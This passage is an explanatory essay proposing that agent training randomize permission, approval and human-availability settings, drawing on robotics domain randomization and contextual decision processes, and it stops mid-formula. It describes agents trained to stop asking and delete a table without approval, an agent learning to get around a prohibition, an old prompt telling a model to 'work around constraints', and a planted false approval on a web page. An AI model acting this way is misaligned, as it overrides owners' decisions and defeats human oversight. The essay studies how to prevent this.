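# Randomizing permission and approval settings across agent training episodes

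## What are permission and approval settings, and what would it mean to randomize them in training?

Randomizing permission and approval settings is a proposed method for training AI agents, which are language models that work toward a goal in several steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a browser. People run the same agent under different rules. Some want it to check with them before any consequential step, some let it act freely, and some leave it working overnight with nobody to ask. Developers would vary these rules from one training attempt to the next so that the agent learns to match its behavior to whichever rules apply.

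Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its database. The agent merges duplicate rows, corrects some column names, and then finds a table that looks unused because no program in the company's code refers to it and nobody has written to it for a long time. The table may be useless, or it may feed a yearly report that someone in finance runs by hand, and there may be no backup. The agent can delete the table, ask a person whether to delete it, or leave it in place and mention it in the final report. If the database's owner is at the keyboard, they can answer a question quickly. In the middle of the night, asking can stall the whole job, so it is better to leave the table and mention it later. If the owner has already said that the database is a throwaway copy and anything unreferenced can be deleted, asking would interrupt them needlessly.

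### Agents, harnesses and episodes

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model its tools, carries out its actions and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request along with standing instructions. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

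Developers train agents of this kind partly by reinforcement learning, which is learning from trial and feedback. In the textbook loop that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, the agent acts, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and training shifts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) toward whatever earned more. One complete attempt at a task, from first instruction to final score, is an episode. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the usual formal version. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *oₜ* and draws its next action from a policy π that depends on the history so far, *Hₜ*, and the goal *g*:

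*aₜ* ~ π(· | *Hₜ*, *g*)

When the episode ends, a reward function assigns 1 for success and 0 otherwise. This setup has no term for a person who might answer a question or for the rules the agent is working under. The rules can influence the agent's actions only if they are reflected in the history or the goal.

### The controls in Codex

OpenAI's Codex has two separate controls, a sandbox and an approval policy. The documentation page *Sandbox* describes the sandbox as the technical boundary that limits which files the agent can change and whether its commands can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing that boundary.

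| Control | Value | Effect |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Sandbox mode | `read-only` | The agent can inspect files; edits and commands need approval |
| Sandbox mode | `workspace-write` | The agent can edit files and run routine commands inside the project folder |
| Sandbox mode | `danger-full-access` | No file or network restrictions |
| Approval policy | `untrusted` | The agent asks before any command outside a trusted set |
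| Approval policy | `on-request` | The agent works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it |
| Approval policy | `never` | No approval prompts |

Users can combine the two controls freely. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for folders under version control, where a user can undo mistakes. For automated checks that run without a user, it lists `read-only` with `never`, so the agent can only read files. Pairing `never` with `danger-full-access` removes all restrictions. Users can also set more detailed permissions. For example, a profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets the agent write to a project but makes one folder inside it read-only, blocks the environment files (which often hold passwords) and allows network traffic only to listed domains.

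Neither control specifies whether anyone is available to answer. A user can choose `on-request` and then step away. On its alignment blog, OpenAI gives this as a practical reason to loosen approvals, since a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch a web page. Its solution is to have a second agent review approval requests in the user's place. A request may therefore get a prompt or late answer from a person, an answer from another model, or no answer. Human availability, meaning whether and how fast a person answers, is a third variable alongside permissions and approval policy. From here on, a "setting" means the combination of all three in one episode.

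### Permission modes in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, puts most of the choice in a single setting. *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, which differ in what the agent can do without asking.

| Mode | What runs without asking |
| :--- | :--- |
| `default` (labeled "Manual") | Reading only |
| `acceptEdits` | Reading, file edits and common file commands |
| `plan` | Reading, plus commands that an automatic classifier approves, where available |
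| `auto` | Everything, with background safety checks |
| `dontAsk` | Only tools the user has approved in advance |
| `bypassPermissions` | Everything |

A few exceptions apply regardless of mode. For example, a user's explicit rule against a tool blocks it even under `bypassPermissions`. In `auto` mode, a second model reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request. By late November 2026, Anthropic had made this the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, so many users now start with a model as the first reviewer.

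Unattended runs start in Manual mode unless the user chooses another. The approval policy then still requires a person's approval, but nobody is available to give it, so Claude Code denies the call unless a rule or program written beforehand approves it. An agent that reaches the suspicious table in such a run gets a refusal, and it can't infer from that refusal whether the table matters.

The harness enforces permissions. As Anthropic explains, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do, but they do not change what Claude Code allows. The model's own habits still matter because the harness may not stop every improper action, as the database case shows. The Codex sandbox covers the command line that Codex supplies but not tools from outside servers, which, as Bolin points out, must enforce their own safeguards. A company might well connect its database through such a tool.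 Codex does require approval for a tool call labeled destructive, but someone has to have attached the label. Where no harness rule applies, what happens to the table depends on whether the model asks for approval.

### How the setting reaches the model

Codex puts the setting into the prompt as text. Before the user's first message, according to Bolin, the harness inserts a message that describes the sandbox, lists the folders the agent can write to and explains when to ask for permission. If the user changes the sandbox or the approval mode partway through, the harness appends a new message in the same format.

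An earlier version of these instructions, preserved in OpenAI's *chore: update "Codex CLI harness, sandboxing, and approvals" section*, explained every possible value and included a notice that the model would be told which ones were active. If it was not told, the model was to assume a writable workspace, a restricted network and a policy of requesting approval after a command failed. Under `on-request`, the model was to seek approval before any potentially destructive action that the user had not explicitly requested, which would usually include deleting the table.

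The wording for `never` was far more forceful. The model could "NEVER ask the user for approval to run commands" and had to "persist and work around constraints" to finish the task. If it had full access, it was to take advantage of it. A model that followed this text closely would have had some reason to delete the table and little reason to leave it. OpenAI has since replaced the passage, in Fouad Matin and Dylan Hurd's *fix(protocol): approval policy never prompt*, with a short notice that the policy is `never` and that the harness will reject commands that request extra permissions. The change log in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex code, dates the replacement to 10 February 2026 and gives the reason as "overly directed language". The new notice doesn't specify what to do instead of asking, so the model's behavior now depends more on what it learned in training.

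### Five levels of autonomy

Product settings differ in name and detail, and a more general scale helps in comparing them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published in June of that year, distinguish five levels by the role the user plays:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares planning and work with the agent and can take over at any time.
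3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent takes the lead.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is blocked, lacks a password or needs a signature on a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other influence.

Feng and colleagues work through one example at all five levels with the same model, tools and request. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still be required to consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which grows with the tools an agent has. Codex has a similar distinction between approval policy and sandbox. In the database example, an agent at level 4 should ask about the table, while an agent at level 5 has to decide on its own whether to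 delete it or report it.

An agent instructed to seek approval for consequential actions still has to recognize which actions are consequential. They list this as an open question for level 4 and expect it to be hard. For example, a table may look unused when it is still in use.

### Why training usually happens with nobody present

A coding task suits reinforcement learning because a program can score it. The agent changes some code, and automated tests determine its reward. Nobody needs to watch, so it is practical to run very large numbers of episodes. But if the agent stops to ask for approval, nobody is there to answer. The episode runs out of time, or finishes with the work incomplete, and scores 0.

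The scoring rule therefore penalizes asking, but it doesn't penalize unauthorized action unless the task's designer tests for it. If the test for the database job checks only for duplicates and column names, an agent that deletes the table passes, and so does one that leaves the table and reports it. An agent that pauses to ask fails, so over many episodes training would push it to stop asking. The direction of this effect follows from the scoring rule, but it would take experiments to find out how strongly it shapes a finished model.

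OpenAI's advice shows a similar gap between testing and use. *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide to one of its coding models, recommends a prompt that the company tuned on internal evaluations for qualities including "bias for action". The prompt discourages the model from ending a turn with clarifying questions unless it is truly blocked. For evaluations, the guide suggests increasing autonomy further or declaring a non-interactive mode, but it says more clarification may be desirable in actual use. This advice concerns prompts and tests, so it is only weak evidence about training rewards. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who says Codex models "are trained in the presence of the harness". The employee mentions tool use, execution loops and recovery from failure, but not approval policies or a person who answers requests.

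### The proposal

Let a setting be *s* = (*p*, *q*, *h*), where *p* stands for the permissions, *q* for the approval policy and *h* for human availability. At the start of each training episode, the training system draws *s* at random from a chosen distribution *D*. It configures the harness to match and normally puts a description of the setting into the prompt. A simulated user, usually another language model with fixed rules, answers the agent's requests quickly, slowly or not at all, as *h* dictates. The reward depends on the setting as well as the task, so that deleting the table without a required approval costs something and asking an available owner does not count as failure. A single policy π learns from all the episodes together, and training seeks the π with the highest average reward:

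maximize over π: E*ₛ*~*D* [ *R*(τ, *g*, *s*) ]

Here τ is the full record of an episode. Developers then test the agent in settings they kept out of training. The idea comes from domain randomization in robotics, where engineers vary properties such as friction and mass in simulation so that a robot can cope with the real world.

It is uncertain whether such training would produce an adaptive policy or an averaged one. An agent with an adaptive policy changes its behavior with the setting. It asks about the table when the owner is there, leaves it with a note at night, and deletes it when the owner has cleared it for deletion. An agent with an averaged policy uses a single behavior everywhere because that behavior scores best on average. For example, an agent that always leaves the table and reports it would do tolerably in every setting, but it would fail to ask an owner who was waiting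 to answer, and it would leave the table in place even when it had clear permission to delete it.

A short search in early December 2026 found no published study that randomizes all three variables during training and measures the result, though several 2026 papers come close. *DelegationBench* (2026) gives models a standing policy and a task and checks whether they act or ask, but it tests existing models rather than training new ones. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) trains voice agents for debt collection on generated procedures whose rules vary. For example, an identity check comes first with probability 0.4, and a restriction on reading the account applies with probability 0.35. It also renumbers and reorders the list of permitted utterances for every conversation, to keep the agent from memorizing an identifier instead of reading the list. This is close to the proposed randomization,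 but the rules concern legal procedure rather than a supervisor's approval.

Two other papers describe training agents to use no more access than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) includes temporary tool errors in its training scenarios, so that the agent learns to retry or look for another low-privilege tool before using a more powerful one. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports safe behavior in all 1,020 episodes on task families absent from training, compared with 689 of 1,020 for the untrained model with the same instructions. That result comes from the most stable of three training runs, so it probably overstates the method's effectiveness somewhat, but it is still good evidence that agents trained to limit their access can also do so on unfamiliar tasks. However, using the least access is right whether or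 not anyone is available to approve more, so an agent could learn to do it perfectly without learning when to ask for more.

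## What did domain randomization achieve in robotics, and how far does the analogy hold?

Robots learn slowly and break easily, so engineers often train them in a physics simulator. No simulator exactly matches the friction of a tabletop, the weight of an arm or the delay before a motor responds, so a policy that works in simulation can fail on the real machine. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists domain randomization among the most common ways to bridge it.

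### How the method works

Engineers choose which properties of the simulator to vary, and over what ranges. The training system draws a value for each property at the start of each simulated episode and trains a single policy across all the episodes. Engineers then load the policy onto the real robot, usually with no further training, and hope that the real values fall within or near the chosen ranges.

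If μ stands for the physical parameters and ρ for the distribution they come from, training seeks the policy π with the highest expected return:

maximize over π: E*μ*~*ρ* [ *J*(π, μ) ], where *J*(π, μ) = E[ Σ*ₜ* *rₜ* | π, μ ]

Here *J* is the average total reward the policy earns under one set of physics parameters, and the outer expectation averages over all the sets. The proposal for approval settings has almost the same objective, with the setting *s* in place of μ. But its reward also depends on *s*, while in most robotics work μ changes what happens when the robot acts and the scoring stays the same.

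### Early results with images and physics

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. Using only crude simulated images, they trained a network to locate simple objects on a table. Each image had random textures, lights and camera position, and up to ten irrelevant objects. The textures were deliberately unrealistic, such as checker patterns in two random colors. On 480 real webcam photographs, the network located objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, which was accurate enough for a robot to pick them out of clutter.

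Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics instead. They trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target while randomizing 95 parameters, most of them once per episode. These included the puck's friction (from 0.1 to 5) and the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times the default). The policy never received these values. One version used a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past states and actions from step to step, so it could in principle work out the friction from how the puck slid.

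| Policy | Physics varied in training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| With memory | Yes | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| No memory, but given the last eight states and actions | Yes | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | Yes | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory | No | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization made the largest difference, and memory appears to have added a good deal more, although a dozen trials are too few to measure that gain precisely. The choice of which parameters to randomize also mattered. When Peng and colleagues stopped varying the time between actions, the success rate of the policy with memory fell from 89% to 29% on the real arm. When they instead left out simulated sensor noise, it fell to 25%. With full randomization, the policy still succeeded 91% of the time after they stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck,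 a change they had not simulated.

### The Rubik's cube and automatic randomization

Choosing the randomization ranges by hand is laborious, and OpenAI's robotics team automated it. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software chose which faces to turn, and the policy had to turn them without dropping the cube.

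Automatic domain randomization starts with a single simulated environment calibrated to the real hand. From time to time, the system sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others as usual, and records how well the policy performs. Once it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the system moves the edge outward by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the system moves the edge back in. Each parameter's range therefore grows only as fast as the policy can handle. In a simpler task, turning a block to a requested orientation, policies learned faster with this gradual growth than when they faced wide ranges from the start, and the wider those initial ranges were, the longer learning took.

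On the real robot hand, a block policy trained with hand-tuned ranges averaged 2.7 successes in a row, while one trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The cube was much harder. Akkaya and colleagues ran ten trials per policy on a scramble of 26 face turns, which required 43 successful moves in all because the hand also had to flip the cube. Their best policy, trained for months, used sensors inside the cube to track the angles of its faces. It completed at least half of the sequence in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. With cameras alone, the figures were 20% and 0%. The policy with hand-tuned ranges never completed half of the sequence.

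### Evidence of learning within an episode

Akkaya and colleagues suspected that the policy was adapting as it ran. They hypothesized that a network with limited capacity cannot memorize a separate solution for every environment if the environments are varied enough, so it has to learn a general procedure for working out which one it is in. If they are right, randomization can produce an adaptive policy without anyone designing the adaptation, which is why the hypothesis matters for approval settings.

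They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. After the 10th and 30th flips, the researchers interfered in one of three ways:

- They wiped the network's memory and left the physics alone. The next flip took longer, and then the times came down again, so the memory must have held something useful.
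- They drew new physical parameters and left the memory alone. Flips slowed down again, and this time the hand also failed more often, probably because the policy was still acting on the old physics.
- They disabled a random joint. Failures jumped and then declined, but the hand never quite did as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start.

Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small separate network to predict, from the contents of the policy's memory alone, whether a parameter was above or below its average. Its predictions were close to chance at the start of an episode, and later reached more than 80% accuracy for the cube's size but only 50% to 60% for its mass. They think the policy stored less about mass because mass mattered less for turning the faces. In the block task, accuracy for block size rose from 68% to 83% as the training ranges widened. That fits their hypothesis,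 but the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of longer training.

### When wide ranges make a policy too cautious

A policy that can't tell which environment it is in has to choose actions that are safe in all of them. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), such a policy may be conservative even on a robot with exactly the expected properties. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that overly broad randomization ranges can produce this caution without fixing the failures engineers see in deployment.

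Narrow randomization ranges can be worse than wide ones. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in matching the commanded forward speed was 0.201 meters per second with tuned ranges, 0.265 with wide ranges, and 0.345 with narrow ones.

One remedy is to choose the distribution better. Engineers can measure the robot first and randomize only what remains uncertain, or fit the distribution to recorded data. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to use such data. For broad uniform ranges, the known bound on the reality gap grows with *N*³ log *N*, where *N* is the number of candidate simulators. Engineers can also learn the distribution during training. In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust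 Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) began training a simulated hopping robot with torso sizes from −0.1 to 0.2, some of them physically impossible. Their algorithm settled on a range from 0.0015 to 0.09, where the task was solvable.

Mozifian and colleagues also gave the policy the physical parameters as an input, a technique called conditioning. A conditioned policy can use different gaits on ice and concrete instead of one compromise gait for both. But a real robot has no readout for friction.

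Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA* (short for Rapid Motor Adaptation), got around this by training a four-legged robot in two stages. In the first stage, the policy receives a compressed summary of the true parameters, such as friction, payload and motor strength. In the second, a separate network learns to predict that summary from the last half-second of the robot's own states and actions. On the real robot, the prediction replaces the true summary. In simulated tests that went slightly beyond the training ranges, the success rates were:

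| Policy | Success in simulation |
| :--- | :--- |
| Plain randomization, parameters unknown | 62.4% |
| Parameters inferred from recent experience | 73.5% |
| True parameters supplied | 76.2% |

Kumar and colleagues describe the policy trained with plain randomization as "very conservative". Inferring the physical conditions gave most of the benefit of having the true values. Trying to estimate the raw physical values did worse than plain randomization, at 56.5%, so the policy benefited from information about how to adjust its behavior and didn't need exact measurements of the world.

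### Outside the training range

Conditions that training never included are a harder test. Song, Mavalankar and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation* that domain randomization offers no performance guarantee in such conditions. In practice, it often helps somewhat. Kumar and colleagues' robot trained with payloads of up to 6 kg but carried 12 kg, its own body weight, with a high success rate. With the inference network switched off, it rarely fell under heavy loads but stopped moving forward.

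*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found similar partial generalization in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Models trained on unvaried scenes did poorly in unfamiliar simulated scenes and on real robots. Varying the camera position and table height brought the largest gains, but varying everything at once worked best.

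Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, argue that engineers can't list every relevant condition in advance, so they let the robot keep learning after deployment. Training produces a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to. They freeze the critic and periodically adjust the policy toward actions it rates highly. The largest reported gain is 80% in the abstract but 50% in the introduction. The method also helped a real four-legged robot with a weight of 2 or 3 kg strapped to one leg. They trained their policies without randomization, so the results don't show how much the method would add to a policy trained with it. The method would also be risky for approval settings, because the critic reflects what earned reward in training, and an agent adjusting toward those outcomes might learn to get around an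 unfamiliar prohibition.

### Hidden physics and announced rules

Adaptation should be easier for a language model agent than for a robot. Codex puts the approval policy in the prompt, whereas a robot isn't told how slippery the floor is, so the agent starts in roughly the same position as the 76.2% policy above, which was given the true values. A language model has also read enough text to have some idea of what "ask before deleting anything" means, while a robot policy has to learn what each of its inputs is for.

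Announcing the rule is not enough, though. Training teaches a policy to use an input only when doing so raises the reward, which may be why the cube policy kept so little information about mass. If an agent earns the same reward whether or not it follows the approval policy, it has no reason to read that part of the prompt. (The conditions under which training favors adapting over averaging need a more formal treatment, which comes next.)

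Human availability is more like friction, since the harness usually doesn't indicate whether anyone is available. But a robot learns about friction from every step it takes, without any extra action. An agent merging duplicate rows learns nothing about whether the database's owner is available unless it sends a question and waits. If unanswered questions reduce reward, the agent may stop asking before it discovers that some owners do answer. The robotics results on inference therefore probably make inferring human availability look easier than it is.

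### Changing the method and changing what is allowed

A robot on ice must walk differently to reach the same place, whereas an approval policy changes which action is right. A robot that misjudges the ice falls, which ends the attempt. The command to delete the unused table works equally well with or without the owner's agreement, so skipping a required approval has no such built-in consequence. Permissions that the harness enforces are closer to physics, because a blocked command fails regardless of what the agent expected.

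The closest robotics parallel is *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025), which studies tasks where a hidden parameter changes the goal as well as the physics. In one simulated task, an arm had to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right without being told the weight. The paper's method, which estimates the weight and feeds the estimate to the policy, scored 555. The same kind of learner with a memory but no such estimate scored 168, and two standard algorithms trained with plain randomization scored 230 and 75. Rapid Motor Adaptation scored 82, but Byrd and colleagues suspect that it had too little training. The results come from three training runs per method, and some vary widely.

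This difference could help or hurt. A robot can use one careful gait on both ice and concrete, but if heavy and light objects belong in different places, no single destination is right for both. A policy that averages across settings loses more reward in the second task, so it has more to gain from adapting. However, this added incentive exists only if the reward changes with the setting, and developers have to write that reward themselves for approval settings.

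The compromise may not be cautious, either. Robots become conservative because training penalizes falling heavily. If training penalizes an agent more for waiting on an absent owner than for deleting a table without permission, deleting the table will score best on average.

### Wording and content

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish visual randomization, where behavior should stay the same, from dynamics randomization, where it should adjust. A robot pushing an object across a table can ignore the table's color but needs to adjust its force to the friction. Similarly, an agent should behave the same way however a permission notice is phrased, but adjust to what the notice says.

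Policies can respond to variation they should ignore. In a pole-balancing game with random background colors, Slaoui and colleagues found that an agent trained on many colors performed unevenly across them and had learned different internal representations for each. They got steadier results by training on one color and penalizing any change in the representation when the color changed. Applying the same penalty to prompts would require care, because an agent gets the phrasing and the content of a rule in the same few sentences, while a robot gets color from its camera and friction largely from its own movements. Changing `on-request` to `never` alters very little text, but it means the agent may no longer ask. *Physical AI* describes a similar balance in robotics, where internal representations have to be alike enough across environments for skills to transfer and distinct enough for the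 policy to apply the right dynamics to each.

Most approval settings, unlike friction, also don't vary along a continuous scale. A robot trained at friction values of 0.2 and 0.6 can interpolate to 0.4, and automatic randomization can gradually raise the upper limit, but there is no setting halfway between `on-request` and `never`. An exception is the time a person takes to answer, which can vary continuously from seconds to hours. For the other settings, robots' success within a range of physical values is weak evidence that an agent will handle a rule it hasn't seen.

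### Settings that are out of date or false

A robot's own movements provide evidence of the friction it faces, but an agent may have to rely on a description of its settings, which can be wrong. The prompt may imply that the owner is available when they have gone home, or a web page that the agent reads may falsely claim that the owner has approved all deletions. The closest parallel in the robotics experiments is sensor noise, and the drop to 25% without it suggests that policies need practice with unreliable inputs. But that noise was random, whereas someone who plants a false approval words it to be convincing. To resist false approvals, an agent has to learn which sources can change its permissions, and varying physical parameters gives a robot no practice at this.

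Settings can also change partway through a task. Codex adds a message after a switch, which makes the change easier to notice than a broken joint, but the older message is still in the prompt, and the agent has to act on the newer one. The cube policy recovered only partly after losing a joint mid-episode, and Akkaya and colleagues suggest that its memory may have "locked in" what it had learned about the intact hand. An agent that has spent an hour deleting tables without needing approval could have a similar problem when its owner switches approvals back on.

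## When does an agent trained across many settings adapt, and when does it average?

Randomized training can produce an adaptive policy only if the agent can tell which setting it is in and the behavior that earns the most reward differs between settings. When both conditions hold, an adaptive policy earns the most reward, but the learning algorithm may still fail to find it.

### One context per episode

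Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the standard formal model. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, probabilities *T* for the next state after each action, a reward function *r* and a distribution ρ of starting states. A contextual one adds a set of contexts, and each context *c* has a decision process of its own:

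*M*(*c*) = (*S*, *A*, *Tᶜ*, *rᶜ*, *ρᶜ*)

All contexts share the same states and actions, but transitions, rewards and starting states may differ. The context stays fixed throughout an episode. Hallak and colleagues had website visitors in mind, whose age or location affects how they respond to a page but doesn't change during a visit.

In the proposal for approval settings, the context is the setting *s*. Human availability changes the transitions, because it determines whether an answer follows a question, and the approval policy changes the rewards. (An owner who switches approvals back on halfway through breaks the assumption of a fixed context, and the model then has to treat the setting as part of the state.)

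Definitions of a contextual Markov decision process differ on whether the agent can see the context. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows the context to be visible or hidden, while *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term only when the context is hidden. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) uses a similar name for a different model, in which the agent observes a new context at every step.

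### What the agent can find out

If the prompt states the setting correctly, the agent can choose its behavior separately for each one. Hallak and colleagues note that with a finite number of visible contexts, one can simply learn a separate model for each. Let *R*(*a*, *s*) be the expected reward of behavior *a* in setting *s*. The best average reward is then

E*ₛ*[ max*ₐ* *R*(*a*, *s*) ] if the agent knows the setting, and

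max*ₐ* E*ₛ*[ *R*(*a*, *s*) ] if it has to use one behavior everywhere.

The average reward from using the best behavior in each setting is never smaller than the best average reward from using one behavior in all of them, and the difference is what the agent can gain by adapting. Maximizing average reward leads to an averaged policy when the agent can't tell the settings apart, but doesn't do so by itself. If one behavior is best in every setting, the agent gains nothing by adapting.

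An agent may still be able to infer a hidden setting during the episode. Hallak and colleagues describe a procedure that groups past episodes into a few types, explores briefly at the start of a new episode to identify its type, and then uses the best policy for that type. A network with memory can learn to do all of this at once, as the cube-turning robot hand seems to have done. Some loss of reward is unavoidable, because the agent has to act before it knows the setting.

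In other cases the episode ends before the agent can learn anything useful. Hallak and colleagues suggest choosing the policy whose worst result across contexts is best, though they note that finding it is intractable in general. Domain randomization usually maximizes the average instead, which can worsen results in some contexts to improve them in others. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained a memoryless policy for a simulated running robot on varied friction and mass. It did well at low friction and poorly elsewhere, and its reward over the full training range was 32% lower than that of a policy trained without variation.

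### The database example in numbers

The agent from the earlier example has found a table that looks unused. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the owner does not want it deleted. Suppose the rewards are as follows (the values are invented, but they keep the arithmetic simple):

- Deleting the table without asking earns 1 if the owner wanted it gone and −4 if not, so on average (1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1 − 5*p*.
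- Asking an owner who is there costs 0.1 for the interruption. The agent then deletes the table only if the owner agrees, and earns (1 − *p*) − 0.1 on average.
- Asking when nobody is there stalls the run and earns 0.
- Leaving the table and reporting it earns 0.35, because it hands the owner a decision that is still open. Once the owner has said no, there is nothing left to report, and leaving the table earns 0.

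The owner is present in half of the episodes.

| Behavior | Owner present | Nobody there | Average at *p* = 0.1 | Average at *p* = 0.3 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Delete without asking | 1 − 5*p* | 1 − 5*p* | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ask | 0.9 − *p* | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Leave and report | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

At *p* = 0.1, an uninformed agent, which can't tell whether the owner is present, does best by always deleting the table, which earns 0.5. An informed agent asks when the owner is present (0.8) and deletes the table otherwise (0.5), for an average of 0.65. At *p* = 0.3, the uninformed agent does best by always leaving the table alone, which earns 0.35. The informed agent asks when the owner is present (0.6) and leaves the table alone otherwise (0.35), for an average of 0.475.

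The averaged policy therefore depends heavily on how risky the action is:

| *p* | Best single behavior | Its reward | Best behavior if informed | Its reward | Gain from adapting |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 0.02 | Delete | 0.9 | Delete in both settings | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Delete | 0.5 | Ask if present, otherwise delete | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | Ask | 0.375 | Ask if present, otherwise leave | 0.55 | 0.175 |
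| 0.3 | Leave | 0.35 | Ask if present, otherwise leave | 0.475 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | Leave | 0.35 | Leave in both settings | 0.35 | 0 |

At *p* = 0.15, the best single behavior is to ask every time, even though this stalls every unattended run. A designer who cared about the worst setting would prefer leaving the table alone, which earns 0.35 whether or not the run is attended.

With these rewards, adapting helps only when *p* is between 0.025 and 0.55. Below that range, even a present owner isn't worth interrupting, and above it the table is so likely to matter that the agent should leave it alone. An agent therefore learns nothing about when to ask from training tasks in which every action is almost certainly safe or almost certainly harmful, however much the settings vary.

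### Asking first and then going on

So far, an unanswered question has ruined the run. Suppose instead that the question times out with a penalty of 0.05, after which the agent can delete the table or leave it as before. The agent can then ask first and treat silence as evidence that nobody is there. At *p* = 0.1 this earns 0.8 with the owner present and 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 without, an average of 0.625. At *p* = 0.3 the average is 0.45. Both averages are only 0.025 below what an agent earns if it knows the setting from the start, so hiding the owner's availability lowers the average reward only slightly when the penalty for finding out is small.

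A longer job reduces the loss further. An agent that meets five such tables at *p* = 0.1 needs only one unanswered question to learn that the owner is away. Its average per table then rises to 0.645, provided it remembers that the question went unanswered and stops asking.

Someone must also be reasonably likely to answer. At *p* = 0.1, asking first beats deleting immediately only if the owner is present in more than one episode in seven. If the owner is present less often than that in training, the best policy is to ask only when the prompt says that someone is there.

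### Labels that are sometimes wrong

The prompt might include a label for whether the owner is present that is correct only with probability *r*. If *p* is again 0.1 and an unanswered question stalls the run, as it did at first, an agent that follows the label earns 0.4*r* + 0.25 on average. Always deleting earns 0.5, so following the label is better only if *r* is above 0.625. A label that is right 60% of the time carries information, but an agent trained on it would do best to ignore it.

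When a time-out does little harm, the agent should ask even if the label indicates that nobody is there, unless the label is right more than about 86% of the time. An unanswered question loses little, while an answer from an owner who is present helps a lot.

This reasoning applies to availability, which the agent can only estimate. The agent must follow a rule that requires approval even when its estimate favors going ahead, so the proposal penalizes breaking the rule.

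### When the reward ignores the setting

Now suppose the grader checks only whether the table is gone and gives a reward of 1 if it is. Deleting without asking scores 1 in every setting. Asking scores less because it carries a penalty of 0.1 and the owner sometimes refuses. Leaving the table still scores 0.35. Deleting without asking is therefore always best, so adding more settings to the training mix doesn't help.

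A small penalty is not enough to fix this. If the agent loses *L* instead of 4 for an unwanted deletion, asking a present owner beats deleting only when *L* × *p* is greater than the 0.1 it loses by asking. At *p* = 0.1, *L* has to be above 1 for the agent to ask, and above 5.5 for it to leave the table in place when nobody is there.

### How much a question is worth

The comparison of *L* × *p* with the cost of a question is a simple case of the value of information, an idea from decision theory that several 2026 papers apply to language models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, start from the agent's beliefs *b* about what the user wants. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected reward of the best action under those beliefs. A question *q* may get different answers *y*, and each one changes the beliefs to *b_y*. The question's value is the average reward the agent can expect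 after hearing the answer, minus what it could expect by acting now:

VoI(*q*) = Σ*_y* *P*(*y* | *q*, *b*) *V*(*b_y*) − *V*(*b*)

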